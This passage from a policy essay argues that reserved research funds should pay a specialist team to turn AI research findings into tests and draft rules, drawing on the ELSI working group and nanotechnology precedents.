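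Some of the reserved money should pay for people who turn findings into tests and draft rules, as ELSI's working group did until 1997. Dolan and colleagues think it is a mistake to expect every research programme to change policy directly, and want funders to say clearly who is responsible for getting results to policymakers. For AI, a specialist team could do that work, so that researchers studying how neural networks store concepts wouldn't have to write regulations too. Congress could also name the agency that must respond to the team's proposals, because in nanotechnology even a specific exposure limit remained only a recommendation.
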